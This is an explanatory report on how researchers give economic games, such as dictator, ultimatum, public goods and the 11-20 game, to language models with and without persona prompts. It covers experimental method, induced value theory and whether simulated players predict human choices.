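# Persona prompts and language model choices in economic games

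## What happens when a language model plays an economic game?

An economic game is a short decision problem with fixed rules and money at stake. Economists use these games to measure how people weigh their own gain against other people's, and how far they expect others to cooperate. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which continue a text one fragment (a token) at a time. The researcher describes a game in writing, asks for a decision and records the answer. Often the text begins with a persona prompt, a passage that describes who the model is or what it cares about, such as a selfish person or a mathematician. In the no-persona condition, the model gets the same task without this passage.

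When a model "gives" 40 dollars in one of these experiments, it outputs the number 40. In many of the experiments, the other player exists only as a phrase in the prompt. The rewards are stated payoffs, amounts that the prompt describes but no one receives. People who play the same games in a laboratory usually receive cash.

### The games and their numbers

In the dictator game, one player receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Someone who cares only about their own money gives nothing, so economists commonly interpret giving as a sign of social preferences, meaning that the player also cares about other people's payoffs, equality or the total payoff. People give about 28% on average, according to Christoph Engel's 2011 review of human experiments, which *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) uses as its benchmark.

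Changing how much a gift is worth to the recipient helps to separate those weights. In the plain game, equal payoffs require a gift of 50 dollars out of 100, and every split has the same total. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, ran versions in which the recipient gets 4 dollars or 25 cents for each dollar given. At 4 dollars, a dictator who wants equal payoffs gives 20, which leaves both players with 80, while one who wants the largest total gives all 100, and the recipient gets 400. At 25 cents, the first dictator gives 80, which leaves both players with 20, and the second gives nothing.

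In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of 100 dollars. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Researchers often ask the responder for a minimum acceptable offer instead of a decision on a specific one. If the minimum is 30 dollars, an offer of 20 leaves both players with nothing, and an offer of 40 leaves the proposer with 60 and the responder with 40. A responder who cares only about money should prefer one dollar to nothing, and a proposer who expects that should offer one dollar. A high offer may come from generosity or from fear of rejection. Comparing it with the same player's gift in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject, gives some idea of which.

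In the trust game, an investor with 100 dollars sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return. If the investor sends 50, the trustee receives 150. If the trustee then returns 75, the investor finishes with 125 and the trustee with 75. A trustee who wants only money returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing, so they miss the chance to turn 100 dollars into 300.

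The public goods game puts a similar problem to a group. Four players hold 20 units each and decide how many to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who paid nothing. One contributed unit becomes 1.6 units, of which 0.4 returns to its giver. A player who contributes *c* ends with

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

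Each player ends with 20 if everyone keeps everything, and with 0.4 × 80 = 32 if everyone gives everything. But a player who keeps all 20 while the other three give all of theirs ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the three contributors get 24 each. A player loses 0.6 on every unit contributed. Keeping everything is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it earns a player more than any alternative, whatever the others do. The numbers vary between studies. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each player receives half of the summed contributions, so full contribution yields 40 each and a player loses only 0.5 on each unit contributed.

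The prisoner's dilemma reduces this to two players and two actions. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore the dominant action for both players, but if both defect, each gets 1, when they could each have gotten 3 by cooperating.

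That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, give the standard formal statement. A combination of actions *a*\* is an equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every action *aᵢ* open to that player,

*uᵢ*(*aᵢ*\*, *a₋ᵢ*\*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*\*),

where *uᵢ* is the player's payoff and *a₋ᵢ*\* is what everyone else does. They use the test to check whether a model's choices line up with the payoffs. It carries no verdict on whether the outcome is any good, and in the public goods game above the equilibrium is the outcome that leaves everyone with 20.

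A game can have equilibria even when some players have no dominant action. If an ultimatum responder will accept nothing below 50 out of 100, and the proposer offers exactly 50, the two are in equilibrium. A lower offer would earn the proposer zero, a higher one would earn less than 50, and the responder gains nothing by naming a different minimum. The same holds if they settle on 30, or on 1. Offering half in the ultimatum game may therefore maximize a model's stated payoff, if the responder is likely to reject less. Contributing to the pot in a one-shot public goods game does not, because keeping the money earns more whatever the other players do.

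Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation the better choice. Over ten rounds against a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, constant cooperation earns 30, while constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. If both players know which round is last, defecting still earns more in that round. Nothing done in round nine can then affect round ten, so the same reasoning favors defecting in round nine and in every earlier round. This reasoning fails when there is no known last round. If each round leads to another with probability *p*, and the partner cooperates until the other player first defects and never again afterwards, cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − *p*) on average and defecting from the start earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or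 more.

### One trial, from prompt to data point

A trial usually begins with a system prompt, a block of text that sets the terms for the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues put the persona there. Their three dictator prompts open as follows:

- Neutral: "You are a decision maker."
- Generous: "You are a generous decision maker."
- Selfish: "You are a selfish decision maker."

The prompts differ by only one word, so the researchers can attribute a difference in the answers to that word. The system prompt adds that the model has a partner in the game. A second message, in the user's turn, gives the rules, the payoffs and the decision question. The model must divide 100 dollars by replying with a single whole number *x*. The other player gets *x* dollars and the model keeps the rest.

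Other studies use longer personas. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) told models to act as a member of a given occupation and listed that occupation's tasks. The no-persona condition varies at least as much between studies. Wang and colleagues specified no persona in the system message. Einwiller and colleagues used the stock line "You are a helpful assistant." as their default and compared it with an empty prompt and with the long system prompts of commercial chatbots. The short lines mostly made little difference, but the long prompt written for DeepSeek's chatbot led several models, including ones from Google and OpenAI, to give larger gifts. Manoranjan and Gaikwad removed the descriptions of their players but kept the job titles and told the models to act strategically. A "persona effect" measured against one of these baselines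 need not equal the effect measured against another.

The model then turns the text into a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one using a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged. At lower settings it exaggerates the differences between them, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token. If a model gives "50" a probability of 80% and "0" a probability of 20%, it answers 50 in about 80 of 100 runs at temperature 1, about 94 at 0.5, and all 100 at 0. Wang and colleagues recommend using each provider's default temperature, which ranged from 0.3 to 1 for the four models they tested. They also found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 did not affect how consistent the models' choices were.

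Because a single sampled answer is weak evidence of how a model tends to choose, researchers repeat the trial. Wang and colleagues collected 100 valid answers per game. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral wordings of the same instruction and ran each ten times. Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the average gift from the model's token probabilities. They took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and used these to weight the amounts. If "50" had 70%, "40" had 10%, "0" had 10% and the remaining 10% went to tokens that are not amounts, the average would be (35 + 4 + 0)/0.9, or about 43 dollars.

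Running a model a hundred times is a poor substitute for testing a hundred people, because the model's answers can vary much less. In Wang and colleagues' dictator game without personas, OpenAI's GPT-4o consistently gave 50 dollars. Across their five decision tasks, its answers had an average standard deviation of about 5% of the available range, compared with 23% for human players. More runs give a better estimate of how a model responds to one wording, but not of how it would respond to another. Einwiller and colleagues found that a Gemini model was far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin".

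Finally, a program extracts a number from the reply. Some studies require a fixed format, such as a number in double square brackets. Einwiller and colleagues let the models answer freely and then had each model convert its own reply into a structured record. Some replies contain no usable number. The model may decline to play because it is an AI, ignore the format, or name an amount outside the allowed range. Researchers usually discard these replies and sample new ones. Wang and colleagues reviewed twelve published studies and found that only four reported how many replies they had discarded, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining replies are typical. They also found that replacing the open question with a menu of 21 amounts significantly shifted the answers in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task.

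Games with several players take more setup. Manoranjan and Gaikwad queried the same model separately for each of four roles, so that no prompt revealed another player's choice, and then combined the four answers into one outcome. In a repeated game, the software normally adds the earlier rounds to each new prompt because the model does not retain them between calls.

### Why economists pay people to play

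Human subjects differ in what they want, and an experimenter cannot see their tastes. But the experimenter can use money to give a worthless token a known value, whatever the subject's character. The economist Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, called this idea induced value theory. Suppose an experimenter promises a subject 10 dollars for the first token they buy, 7 for the second and 4 for the third, and the market price is 5. A miser and a spendthrift will both buy two, because they would lose a dollar on the third.

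Let *R*(*q*) be the payment for *q* tokens, *p* the price per token and *U* the subject's unknown utility for money. The subject maximizes *U*(*R*(*q*) − *pq*), which requires *U*′ × (*R*′(*q*) − *p*) = 0. If more money is always better, *U*′ is positive and can be divided out, so the subject buys tokens until *R*′(*q*) = *p*. Smith called the assumption that people always want more of the reward "nonsatiation", and by 1982 had a list of five conditions, which Healy goes through one by one in the course slides *ExpEcon Methods*.

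Nonsatiation is the condition that a stated payoff most clearly fails to meet. A model may well pick the larger number, but the experimenter cannot rely on an existing desire for dollars that the model will never hold or spend. Saliency requires that rewards depend on the subject's actions in a way the subject understands, so a flat fee for turning up does not qualify. A prompt can meet half of this requirement by stating exactly which choice leads to which payoff, but it fails the other half because no choice leads to any payment.

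Smith's third condition, dominance (which is unrelated to dominant actions), requires rewards large enough to outweigh whatever else the subject cares about, such as the tedium of the task. Experimenters meet this condition by raising the pay or adding a small commission on every trade. With a model, an experimenter can change "10 dollars" to "10 million dollars" at no cost, but this gives the model no larger reward to outweigh a trained habit of splitting things equally or doing what the prompt seems to ask.

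Privacy means that subjects know only their own payoffs, which keeps envy and kindness out of market experiments. A prompt can leave out the other player's payoffs as easily as a laboratory can hide them. Experimenters deliberately drop this condition in sharing games, with both people and models, because these games measure concern for the other player. The last condition, parallelism, is that laboratory results carry over to the outside world, which only comparisons between the two can establish.

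Wang and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from the lack of pay. They argue that incentives exist partly to stop people from giving careless or insincere answers, and that a model with no utility function of its own has less reason to misreport. They add that the evidence on whether real money changes human behaviour is inconclusive. In their tests, removing the hypothetical incentive did not substantially change how consistent the models' choices were. This is a fair defence of the data as a record of what models output, but it gives less support to any claim that a model wanted the money, because an incentive that can be removed without effect was probably not influencing the choices much.

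*Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) briefly discusses instructing subjects to act as if their profits were real. Smith wrote that such role-playing can be informative, but that its results are likely to be more sensitive to the particular experimenter, the group of subjects and the complexity of the task. Every experiment with payoffs that are stated but not paid is role-playing of this kind, and the shifts that come with a currency label or a menu of answers are the sort of sensitivity Smith had in mind.

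### Role or payoffs?

A persona prompt and a payoff table suggest two different ways of deciding. The organizational scholars James March and Johan Olsen described both in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders* (1998), writing about how people and states behave. Under the logic of expected consequences, an actor compares the likely results of the alternatives and picks the one that best serves its aims. Under the logic of appropriateness, an actor works out which identity or role the situation evokes and does what that role requires.

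*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each logic as a list of questions. The consequential chooser asks what the options are, what would follow from each and which has the highest expected value. The other chooser asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" The theory is about human beings, modeled as if each had a language model in the head, but the lists also fit the experiments closely. A payoff table provides the information for the first list, and a persona prompt answers the second list's question about what kind of person the chooser is.

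Role-following means choosing what fits the assigned identity, even where another action pays more. Payoff-following means choosing the action with the highest stated payoff to oneself, whatever the identity or wording. Many experiments cannot distinguish the two because both lead to the same choice, as when a "selfish" dictator keeps all 100 dollars. Distinguishing them requires a game in which they lead to different choices, such as one where a devoted environmentalist earns the most by polluting. Manoranjan and Gaikwad are among those who have deliberately built such conflicts.

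March and Olsen expected most actions to involve both logics. One possibility they considered is that the clearer logic dominates, so people follow their role or the payoffs depending on which is more precise. This is easy to test in language models by comparing prompts that print the payoff table with prompts that leave the incentives implicit in a story. They also considered that one logic might be a special case of the other. Leibo and colleagues take this view, treating calculation as a practice that people learn to regard as proper in certain situations. If so, a model that maximizes its stated payoff after being told to "act strategically" may be playing the role of a strategist. To count as payoff-following, its choice would have to stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

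Goldmann (2005), in *Appropriateness and consequences*, objected that the logic of appropriateness and the logic of consequences overlap considerably, and that it is unclear whether they are theories, perspectives or ideal types. The distinction probably is that loose as a general account of why people act, but an experiment only needs two actions, one that suits the role and another that pays more.

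### Learning about people and learning about models

Researchers run these trials for two purposes, and whether an answer counts as a failure or a finding can depend on the purpose. Some researchers want to learn about people, so they use the model as a cheap substitute for human subjects, which the economist John Horton named *homo silicus*. The persona prompt selects what sort of person to simulate. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) describes Concordia, a system whose simulated people decide what to do by asking what situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person would do there. The case for this approach is that if a model prompted to speak for a group reproduces that group's attitudes, then agents built this way can represent its members with some fidelity. These researchers judge the model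 by how closely its answers match human data.

Other researchers want to learn about the models themselves, because companies are starting to use them as agents that negotiate, buy and allocate resources on someone's behalf. These researchers treat a persona as an experimental treatment, so they mainly need to compare the same model with and without it. Wang and colleagues, who also study the models themselves, advise leaving personas out unless the research question requires them.

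The most common result in Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games was an even split. This is wrong as a forecast of human behaviour, since people keep more than two thirds on average, but it does describe how those models divide money when they aren't given a persona. The lack of payment also matters differently depending on whether researchers want to simulate people or understand the model itself. A simulated subject can be useful without wanting anything, provided its answers match those of people who were paid. A claim about what motivates the model has no such outside check, so it has to rest on how the model's choices change when researchers alter the role, the payoffs and the wording separately.

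## What is the homo silicus programme?

Economists have long reasoned about an imaginary person, *homo economicus*, who pursues fixed goals and never miscalculates. They give this person a budget, information and preferences, and deduce what the person will choose. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed treating a language model the same way. The researcher writes the budget, information and preferences into a prompt and observes what the model chooses. Horton, Filippas and Manning explain in their talk slides, *Large Language Models as Economic Agents*, that "silicus" refers to the silicon in computer chips.

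The first version used only GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, and its experiments cost about 50 dollars in total. *Large language models as economic agents* (Filippas, Horton and Manning, 2024) is a two-page conference version. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) reran the experiments on newer models, added a fifth experiment, and tested whether personas fitted to one set of human choices could predict another. They explain in footnotes that their purpose is to use the models to understand people, though they consider studying the models themselves worthwhile.

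The authors also declare two financial interests. Horton is an economic adviser to Anthropic, which makes one of the models they test, and all three have a stake in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts their simulations. Their code is public, so other researchers can rerun the experiments.

### Why a language model might stand in for a person

The argument begins with training. In the first phase, a model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote, and the penalty for wrong predictions favors accurate probabilities. Suppose 30% of the people who write about a certain offer go on to reject it. A model that gives rejection the probability *q* has an average penalty of

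−0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest at *q* = 0.3. In later phases, developers adjust the model so that it follows instructions and gives answers that human raters like. Horton and colleagues conclude that a language model is an implicit computational model of a human being, and that this holds for economic scenarios as well as for other prompts.

These phases can work against each other. The penalty argument applies to the first, and a model later tuned to be helpful may no longer reproduce the frequencies in the text. The slides by Horton and colleagues list this as an obstacle and suggest telling the model that it is a character in a play. In the 2026 paper, they treat the tuning mostly as an advantage, because a model that follows instructions will act on the preferences a researcher assigns. This is a good reason to expect a model to follow its persona, but a weaker reason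 to expect it to behave like a person.

The next premise is that the training data contain a lot of social information. People write about what to buy, how to bargain and whether to take a job, and a model can pick up regularities from this text that no economist has described. The training data also include much of the published social science. Horton originally relied on the first kind of text and worried that the second would make models behave as economists' theories predict. The revised paper treats both as useful, on the grounds that a good model of people should incorporate what researchers have found out about them.

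Economists usually trust what people do over what they say, and a language model has learned from what people say. Horton replies that the training text includes people explaining their real intentions and isn't mainly people lying about their price. His example comes from his father, who runs a construction company and learned to read upside down because the other side in a negotiation often writes its limit on paper. People who write in public are also an unusual sample, but Horton argues that many economic questions don't need a representative one, since nearly everyone buys less when the price goes up. That argument works for the direction of an effect, but it doesn't help much with estimating what share of people will split money equally, which is what the games in this report measure.

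Critics also worry that a model blends everyone's views into an average. Horton and colleagues answer that a model works more like a random number generator. If it learned from millions of people reporting random numbers between 0 and 1, it would return many different numbers, not 0.5 every time. That follows from the training penalty, but it fits the results poorly. GPT-4o repeatedly gave exactly half in Wang and colleagues' dictator game, and Horton observed in 2023 that the models lacked the natural variation among people unless he assigned them different preferences.

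If both premises hold, a researcher can give the model a situation and a character and watch what it does. Information left out of the prompt can also affect the result. In a hiring experiment, 43 models chose between two dishwasher applicants, one with a year's experience and one with none, with and without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. When the prompt gave the typical wage as $12, the minimum wage increased the average experience of the person hired by about three months. Without that sentence, the increase was about one month. Horton and colleagues suggest that the models infer a typical wage from the applicants' wage requests, which the minimum wage itself changes. They note that people might do the same, but stating the typical wage in the prompt makes the intended assumption clear.

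### More like theory than data collection

Horton and colleagues compare the experiments to economic theory, although they have treatments, samples and regressions like empirical work. Their example is the puzzle of why large firms pay more than small ones for similar workers. A theorist who assumes perfect competition and free movement between jobs will predict no difference. Theory is still useful when this prediction fails, because the theorist can add a mechanism that the model left out and try again. A researcher with a language model could simulate someone choosing between a startup and a large company. If the simulated worker keeps mentioning the risk of layoffs, that risk may be worth measuring in real firms.

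On this view, the model's output is a hypothesis, and the evidence still has to come from people. A poor match with human data doesn't necessarily discredit the approach, just as a poor first model doesn't discredit theory. The homo silicus paper also answers the objection that these experiments are just simulations, which economists tend to distrust. In older agent-based models, the researcher programs the agents' rules and reports what they produce. With a language model, the researcher chooses the prompt but cannot dictate the answer.

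They also claim an advantage over equations. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, whose dictator games the paper reuses, described a player B who divides money with a player A by the formula

*U* = *k* × (A's payoff) + (1 − *k*) × (B's payoff).

The weight *k* takes one value when B is ahead and another when B is behind. The formula has no term for a third player or for a friendship between A and B, but a researcher can add either to a prompt in one sentence. However, anyone can trace exactly why the formula makes a given prediction, while a surprising answer from a language model may reflect something about people or only an odd reading of the prompt.

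Horton and colleagues applied this approach to a dispute about how people value lotteries. The economist Ryan Oprea had found that people misjudge the value of a gamble in much the same way when he removes the risk and pays them the average outcome. He took this as a sign that people struggle with complexity, but other researchers suspected that his subjects had misunderstood the instructions. Horton and colleagues told models that they were very bad at math, average at math or a mathematical genius. The more capable models mostly gave the correct value, but when told they were very bad at math, they made the same pattern of errors as people, with and without risk. Horton and colleagues read this as support for Oprea, while accepting that only human data can settle the dispute. They are right to be cautious, because a model told to be bad at math may be reproducing a common idea of the mistakes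 such a person makes.

### Six opinions about a snow shovel

In 1986, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from 15 to 20 dollars the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4, using six personas: socialist, leftist, liberal, moderate, conservative and libertarian. They set the new price at 16, 20, 40 or 100 dollars and collected 100 answers for each combination of persona and price, or 2,400 in total.

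The persona mattered far more than the price. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair), libertarians rated the increases about 2.3 points higher than socialists did. Each additional dollar lowered the rating by 0.006, so going from 16 to 100 dollars lowered it by only half a point. In the paper's regressions, the personas alone explain 80% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 4% for the price alone. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were the same.

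GPT-4 could have memorised this famous example, so the authors ran three more versions of the experiment, with 2,400 trials each. The first translated the question into ten languages. The second used ten variations written by GPT-4, such as a bakery raising the price of bread before a holiday. The third used ten "adversarial" variations, also written by GPT-4, which were meant to make people with the same politics answer differently. The order from left to right held in both sets of variations but partly broke down in translation, where liberals found the increases slightly fairer than moderates did, and conservatives were almost indistinguishable from moderates. The authors suggest that the political labels mean different things in other languages.

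This is decent evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on the snow shovel scenario. It would be stronger if the adversarial versions had not come from GPT-4, because a model may not be good at finding questions that would make it fail.

It is hard to compare the personas' answers with the 82%, because Kahneman and colleagues said little about their subjects' politics and asked about only one of the four new prices. Horton and colleagues speculate that a sample from Toronto and Vancouver leaned left. That would fit the result, since the left-leaning personas always called the 20-dollar price unfair or very unfair. But without a record of the subjects' politics, researchers can easily pick a mix of personas that gives the right total.

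The study also shows that a promising result can disappear when the model changes. With GPT-3, Horton found that conservatives called every increase unfair, while moderates and libertarians accepted the smaller ones. He suggested exploring the difference between conservatives and libertarians. In the GPT-4 results, conservatives tolerate the increases more than moderates do but less than libertarians do. A researcher who had taken the first result to a human laboratory might have been testing a quirk of one model.

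### Six ways to divide the money

The dictator games come from *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002). In each game, Person B picked one of two fixed divisions of money between A and B, rather than choosing an amount to give. The experimenters paid out on a random selection of these choices. Each game's name shows whether it was played in Barcelona or Berkeley.

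Horton and colleagues gave six of these games to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and a DeepSeek model. Each model played every game 100 times without a persona and 100 times with each of three one-sentence personas. The self-interested persona read "You only care about your own payoff". The efficient persona described the model as caring only about the two players' combined payoff, and the inequity-averse persona described it as caring only about fairness.

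The table gives A's payoff first, then B's. It also shows what a perfectly consistent player of each type would choose, next to the share of people who chose Left.

| Game | Left | Right | Efficient | Inequity-averse | Self-interested | People choosing Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | 400, 400 | 750, 375 | Right | Left | Left | 52% |
| Barc8 | 300, 600 | 700, 500 | Right | Right | Left | 67% |
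| Berk15 | 200, 700 | 600, 600 | Right | Right | Left | 27% |
| Berk23 | 800, 200 | 0, 0 | Left | Right | Left | 100% |
| Berk26 | 0, 800 | 400, 400 | Tie | Right | Left | 78% |
| Berk29 | 400, 400 | 750, 400 | Right | Left | Tie | 31% |

Without personas, the models differed from people and from each other. Llama tended to choose selfishly, while the other three tended to choose the larger total. The original article was almost certainly in the training data of all four models, so training on an account of an experiment was not enough to make them reproduce its results.

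With personas, the models nearly always made the choice in the table. The main exception was Berk23, where the inequity-averse persona should prefer that both players get nothing. Llama and DeepSeek did not choose this, and neither had GPT-3 or any of the 36 people in the original experiment. It is debatable whether these models failed to follow the persona, because "fairness" doesn't obviously require destroying 1,000 units of money.

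Whether a persona changes choices depends on the model. In Horton's first version, only the most capable GPT-3 model adjusted its choices to suit the persona. The weaker ones almost always chose Left, whatever he told them to care about. This could reflect selfishness or a tendency to pick the first option listed, which was Left.

### Mixing personas to match people

No single persona resembles the human subjects, who disagreed in five of the six games. Horton therefore suggested combining the personas in proportions that match the human choices, and estimated a population that was 15% fair, 32% efficient and 52% selfish. Horton and colleagues later tested this approach on other games, using a method that Manning and Horton developed in 2025.

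The method chooses a weight for each persona. In any game, the predicted share choosing Left is

*w*<sub>E</sub> × *p*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>I</sub> × *p*<sub>I</sub> + *w*<sub>S</sub> × *p*<sub>S</sub>,

where each *p* is the share of that persona's answers that were Left. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. A computer finds the weights that make the squared differences from the human shares as small as possible across the six games. For GPT-4o the result was 0.37 efficient, 0.10 inequity-averse and 0.53 self-interested. For the other three models, the inequity-averse persona got no weight at all.

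Suppose each persona plays exactly as in the table. In Barc2, the inequity-averse and self-interested players choose Left, so the GPT-4o mixture predicts that 10% + 53% = 63% of players choose Left, compared with 52% of people. In Berk15, only the self-interested players choose Left, so the mixture predicts 53%, about twice the human share of 27%.

Different weights wouldn't solve the problem with Berk15. Only the self-interested type chooses Left in Berk15 and Barc8, so any mixture of these ideal types must predict the same share of Left choices in both games. But people chose Left 67% of the time in Barc8 and 27% in Berk15. In both games B can give up 100 so that A gains 400, but this leaves B with less than A in Barc8 and the same as A in Berk15. Charness and Rabin found that people were much less willing to make the sacrifice when it put them behind.

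Their formula can account for this. Suppose a person gives A's payoff a weight of 0.25 when ahead and zero when behind. In Berk15, Left is worth 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 700 = 575 to this person and Right is worth 600, so they share. In Barc8, Left is worth 0.25 × 300 + 0.75 × 600 = 525 and Right is worth 500, so they don't. One person with mixed motives can therefore choose differently in the two games, which a group of people with one motive each cannot reproduce. Horton and colleagues say it would be too strong to infer from a good fit that real dictators are a mixture of these three types.

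A chart in the 2026 paper shows 31% of people choosing Left in Berk29, but the list of human shares used to explain the fitting has 0.68. In Charness and Rabin's original table, 31% of the 26 people chose Left and 69% chose Right, so the chart is correct. The error probably didn't affect the weights. If the self-interested players choose Right when their own payoff is tied, fitting the ideal types to 0.31 gives weights of 0.37, 0.10 and 0.54, almost exactly the published ones for GPT-4o. Fitting them to 0.68 gives 0.27, 0.23 and 0.50.

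### Trying the mixture on new games

A mixture fitted to six games ought to do fairly well on those six, so Horton and colleagues set a harder test with six two-stage games from the same 2002 article. In these games, Person A can take a fixed division or let B choose between two others. In Berk27, for instance, A can take 500 for each player or let B decide whether A gets 800 and B gets 200, or both get nothing. They drew 100 agents for each model according to its weights and had every agent play both roles five times in each game.

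The mean squared error was 0.094 for the mixtures and 0.182 for the models without personas, which correspond to typical errors of about 31 and about 43 percentage points. Across the chart's 48 combinations of model, game and role, the mixture was closer to people than the model without personas in 28, further away in 12 and no different in 8.

The largest increases in error, 42 points each, appear to be for Person A in Berk32 and Person B in Berk21. This is odd because ideal personas would have done well in both. In Berk32, A can take 450 and leave B with 900, or let B choose between two divisions that give A at most 400. Efficient and self-interested players should both take the 450. Every fitted mixture would then predict that at least 90% of players take it, and 85% of people did. In Berk21, B chooses between the same two divisions as in Barc2, where the ideal mixtures again come within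 10 points of people's choices. If the error went up by 42 points in these games, some agents can't have been playing their assigned type, even though they had done so almost perfectly in the simpler games.

Halving the squared error is also less impressive than it sounds, because Horton and colleagues compare the mixtures only with models that have no persona. Those models often give the same answer nearly every time, so they miss badly when people are divided. Predicting a 50% split for every choice, with no knowledge of the games, would have given a mean squared error of 0.068 against Charness and Rabin's data, lower than the mixtures' 0.094. In the six games used for fitting, the ideal GPT-4o mixture beats that guess, with an error of about 0.036 compared with 0.074. The personas clearly brought the models closer to people in the new games, but much of the gain may have come from making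 the answers more varied, whether or not the three motives were the right ones.

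## Do simulated players predict what people do?

Whether simulated players, such as the fitted mixtures of personas, predict what people do depends on the test. The easiest test is to match the average answer. Suppose half of all dictators give nothing and half give 50 dollars. A model that gives 25 every time matches the average, even though no person gave 25. Matching the spread of answers is harder, but a model told to pick 0 or 50 at random could do it. The hardest test is to predict the results of a new experiment. For example, people may change their gifts if the recipient gets four dollars for each dollar given, but the random model would still pick 0 or 50. This test is also the most useful, because a researcher who already has the human data has little need for a simulation.

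### The 11-20 game

The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed the 11-20 money request game in 2012 to measure how many steps ahead people think. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Asking for 20 guarantees the most money, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. One who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In the level-*k* model of reasoning, a request of 20 − *k* suggests *k* steps of this kind.

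The game has no equilibrium in which each player always requests the same number, because the best reply to any request above 11 is one shekel less, and the best reply to 11 is 20. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both players choose at random, with probabilities that give every request from 15 to 20 the same expected payoff. A player who requests 20 always gets 20 shekels. A player who requests 19 gets, on average, 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player requests 20, so that chance must be 5% for the two payoffs to be equal. The same calculation gives probabilities of 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15.

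Arad and Rubinstein also ran two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the costless version, every request below 20 pays a flat 17 shekels plus any bonus, so asking for less costs nothing extra. The table shows the percentage of players who made each request.

| | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 11–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
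| **Equilibrium, basic version** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| **People, basic version (108)** | 6 | 12 | 30 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| **People, cycle version (72)** | 13 | 47 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| **People, costless version (53)** | 15 | 40 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Most people in the basic version asked for 17 or 18, which suggests two or three steps of reasoning. A request of 17 was also the best choice against these opponents. It would have earned an average of 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels, compared with 20.2 for a request of 19.

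*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on the basic version of the game, 1,000 times each. GPT-4 chose 19 every time, and Claude 3 Sonnet nearly always chose 20. GPT-3.5's choices varied but averaged 15.5, well below the usual human request.

To compare each model with people, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of shares *p* and *q* is

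KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

and is large when *q* gives a low probability to something that is common in *p*. The Jensen-Shannon version measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two, *m*, and takes the mean of KL(*p*, *m*) and KL(*q*, *m*). It runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The eight models scored between 0.39 and 0.56, with GPT-4 at 0.50. Choosing each of the ten numbers equally often would have scored about 0.14, so every model did much worse than random guessing.

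Gao and colleagues then tried most of the usual ways to improve a model's answers:

- **Wording.** They asked the models to think step by step, to take a deep breath, or to treat the task as important to someone's career. Most scores stayed above 0.4.
- **Roles and languages.** Telling GPT-4 that it was a human player or a rational player changed nothing. Asking in Chinese moved its answer from 19 to 20.
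- **Demographic personas.** They recruited 143 Americans to play the game and gave the models each person's age, income, religion and other details. The answers became neither more varied nor more human.
- **Examples.** With three sample answers in the prompt, the models mostly copied numbers close to the samples.
- **The original article.** Giving GPT-4 access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper lowered its score to 0.13, about as good as random guessing.
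- **Further training.** Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of human choices, scored 0.20. GPT-4o, trained on the 108 original answers with reconstructed reasons, reached 0.01, and a statistical test could not distinguish its answers from people's.

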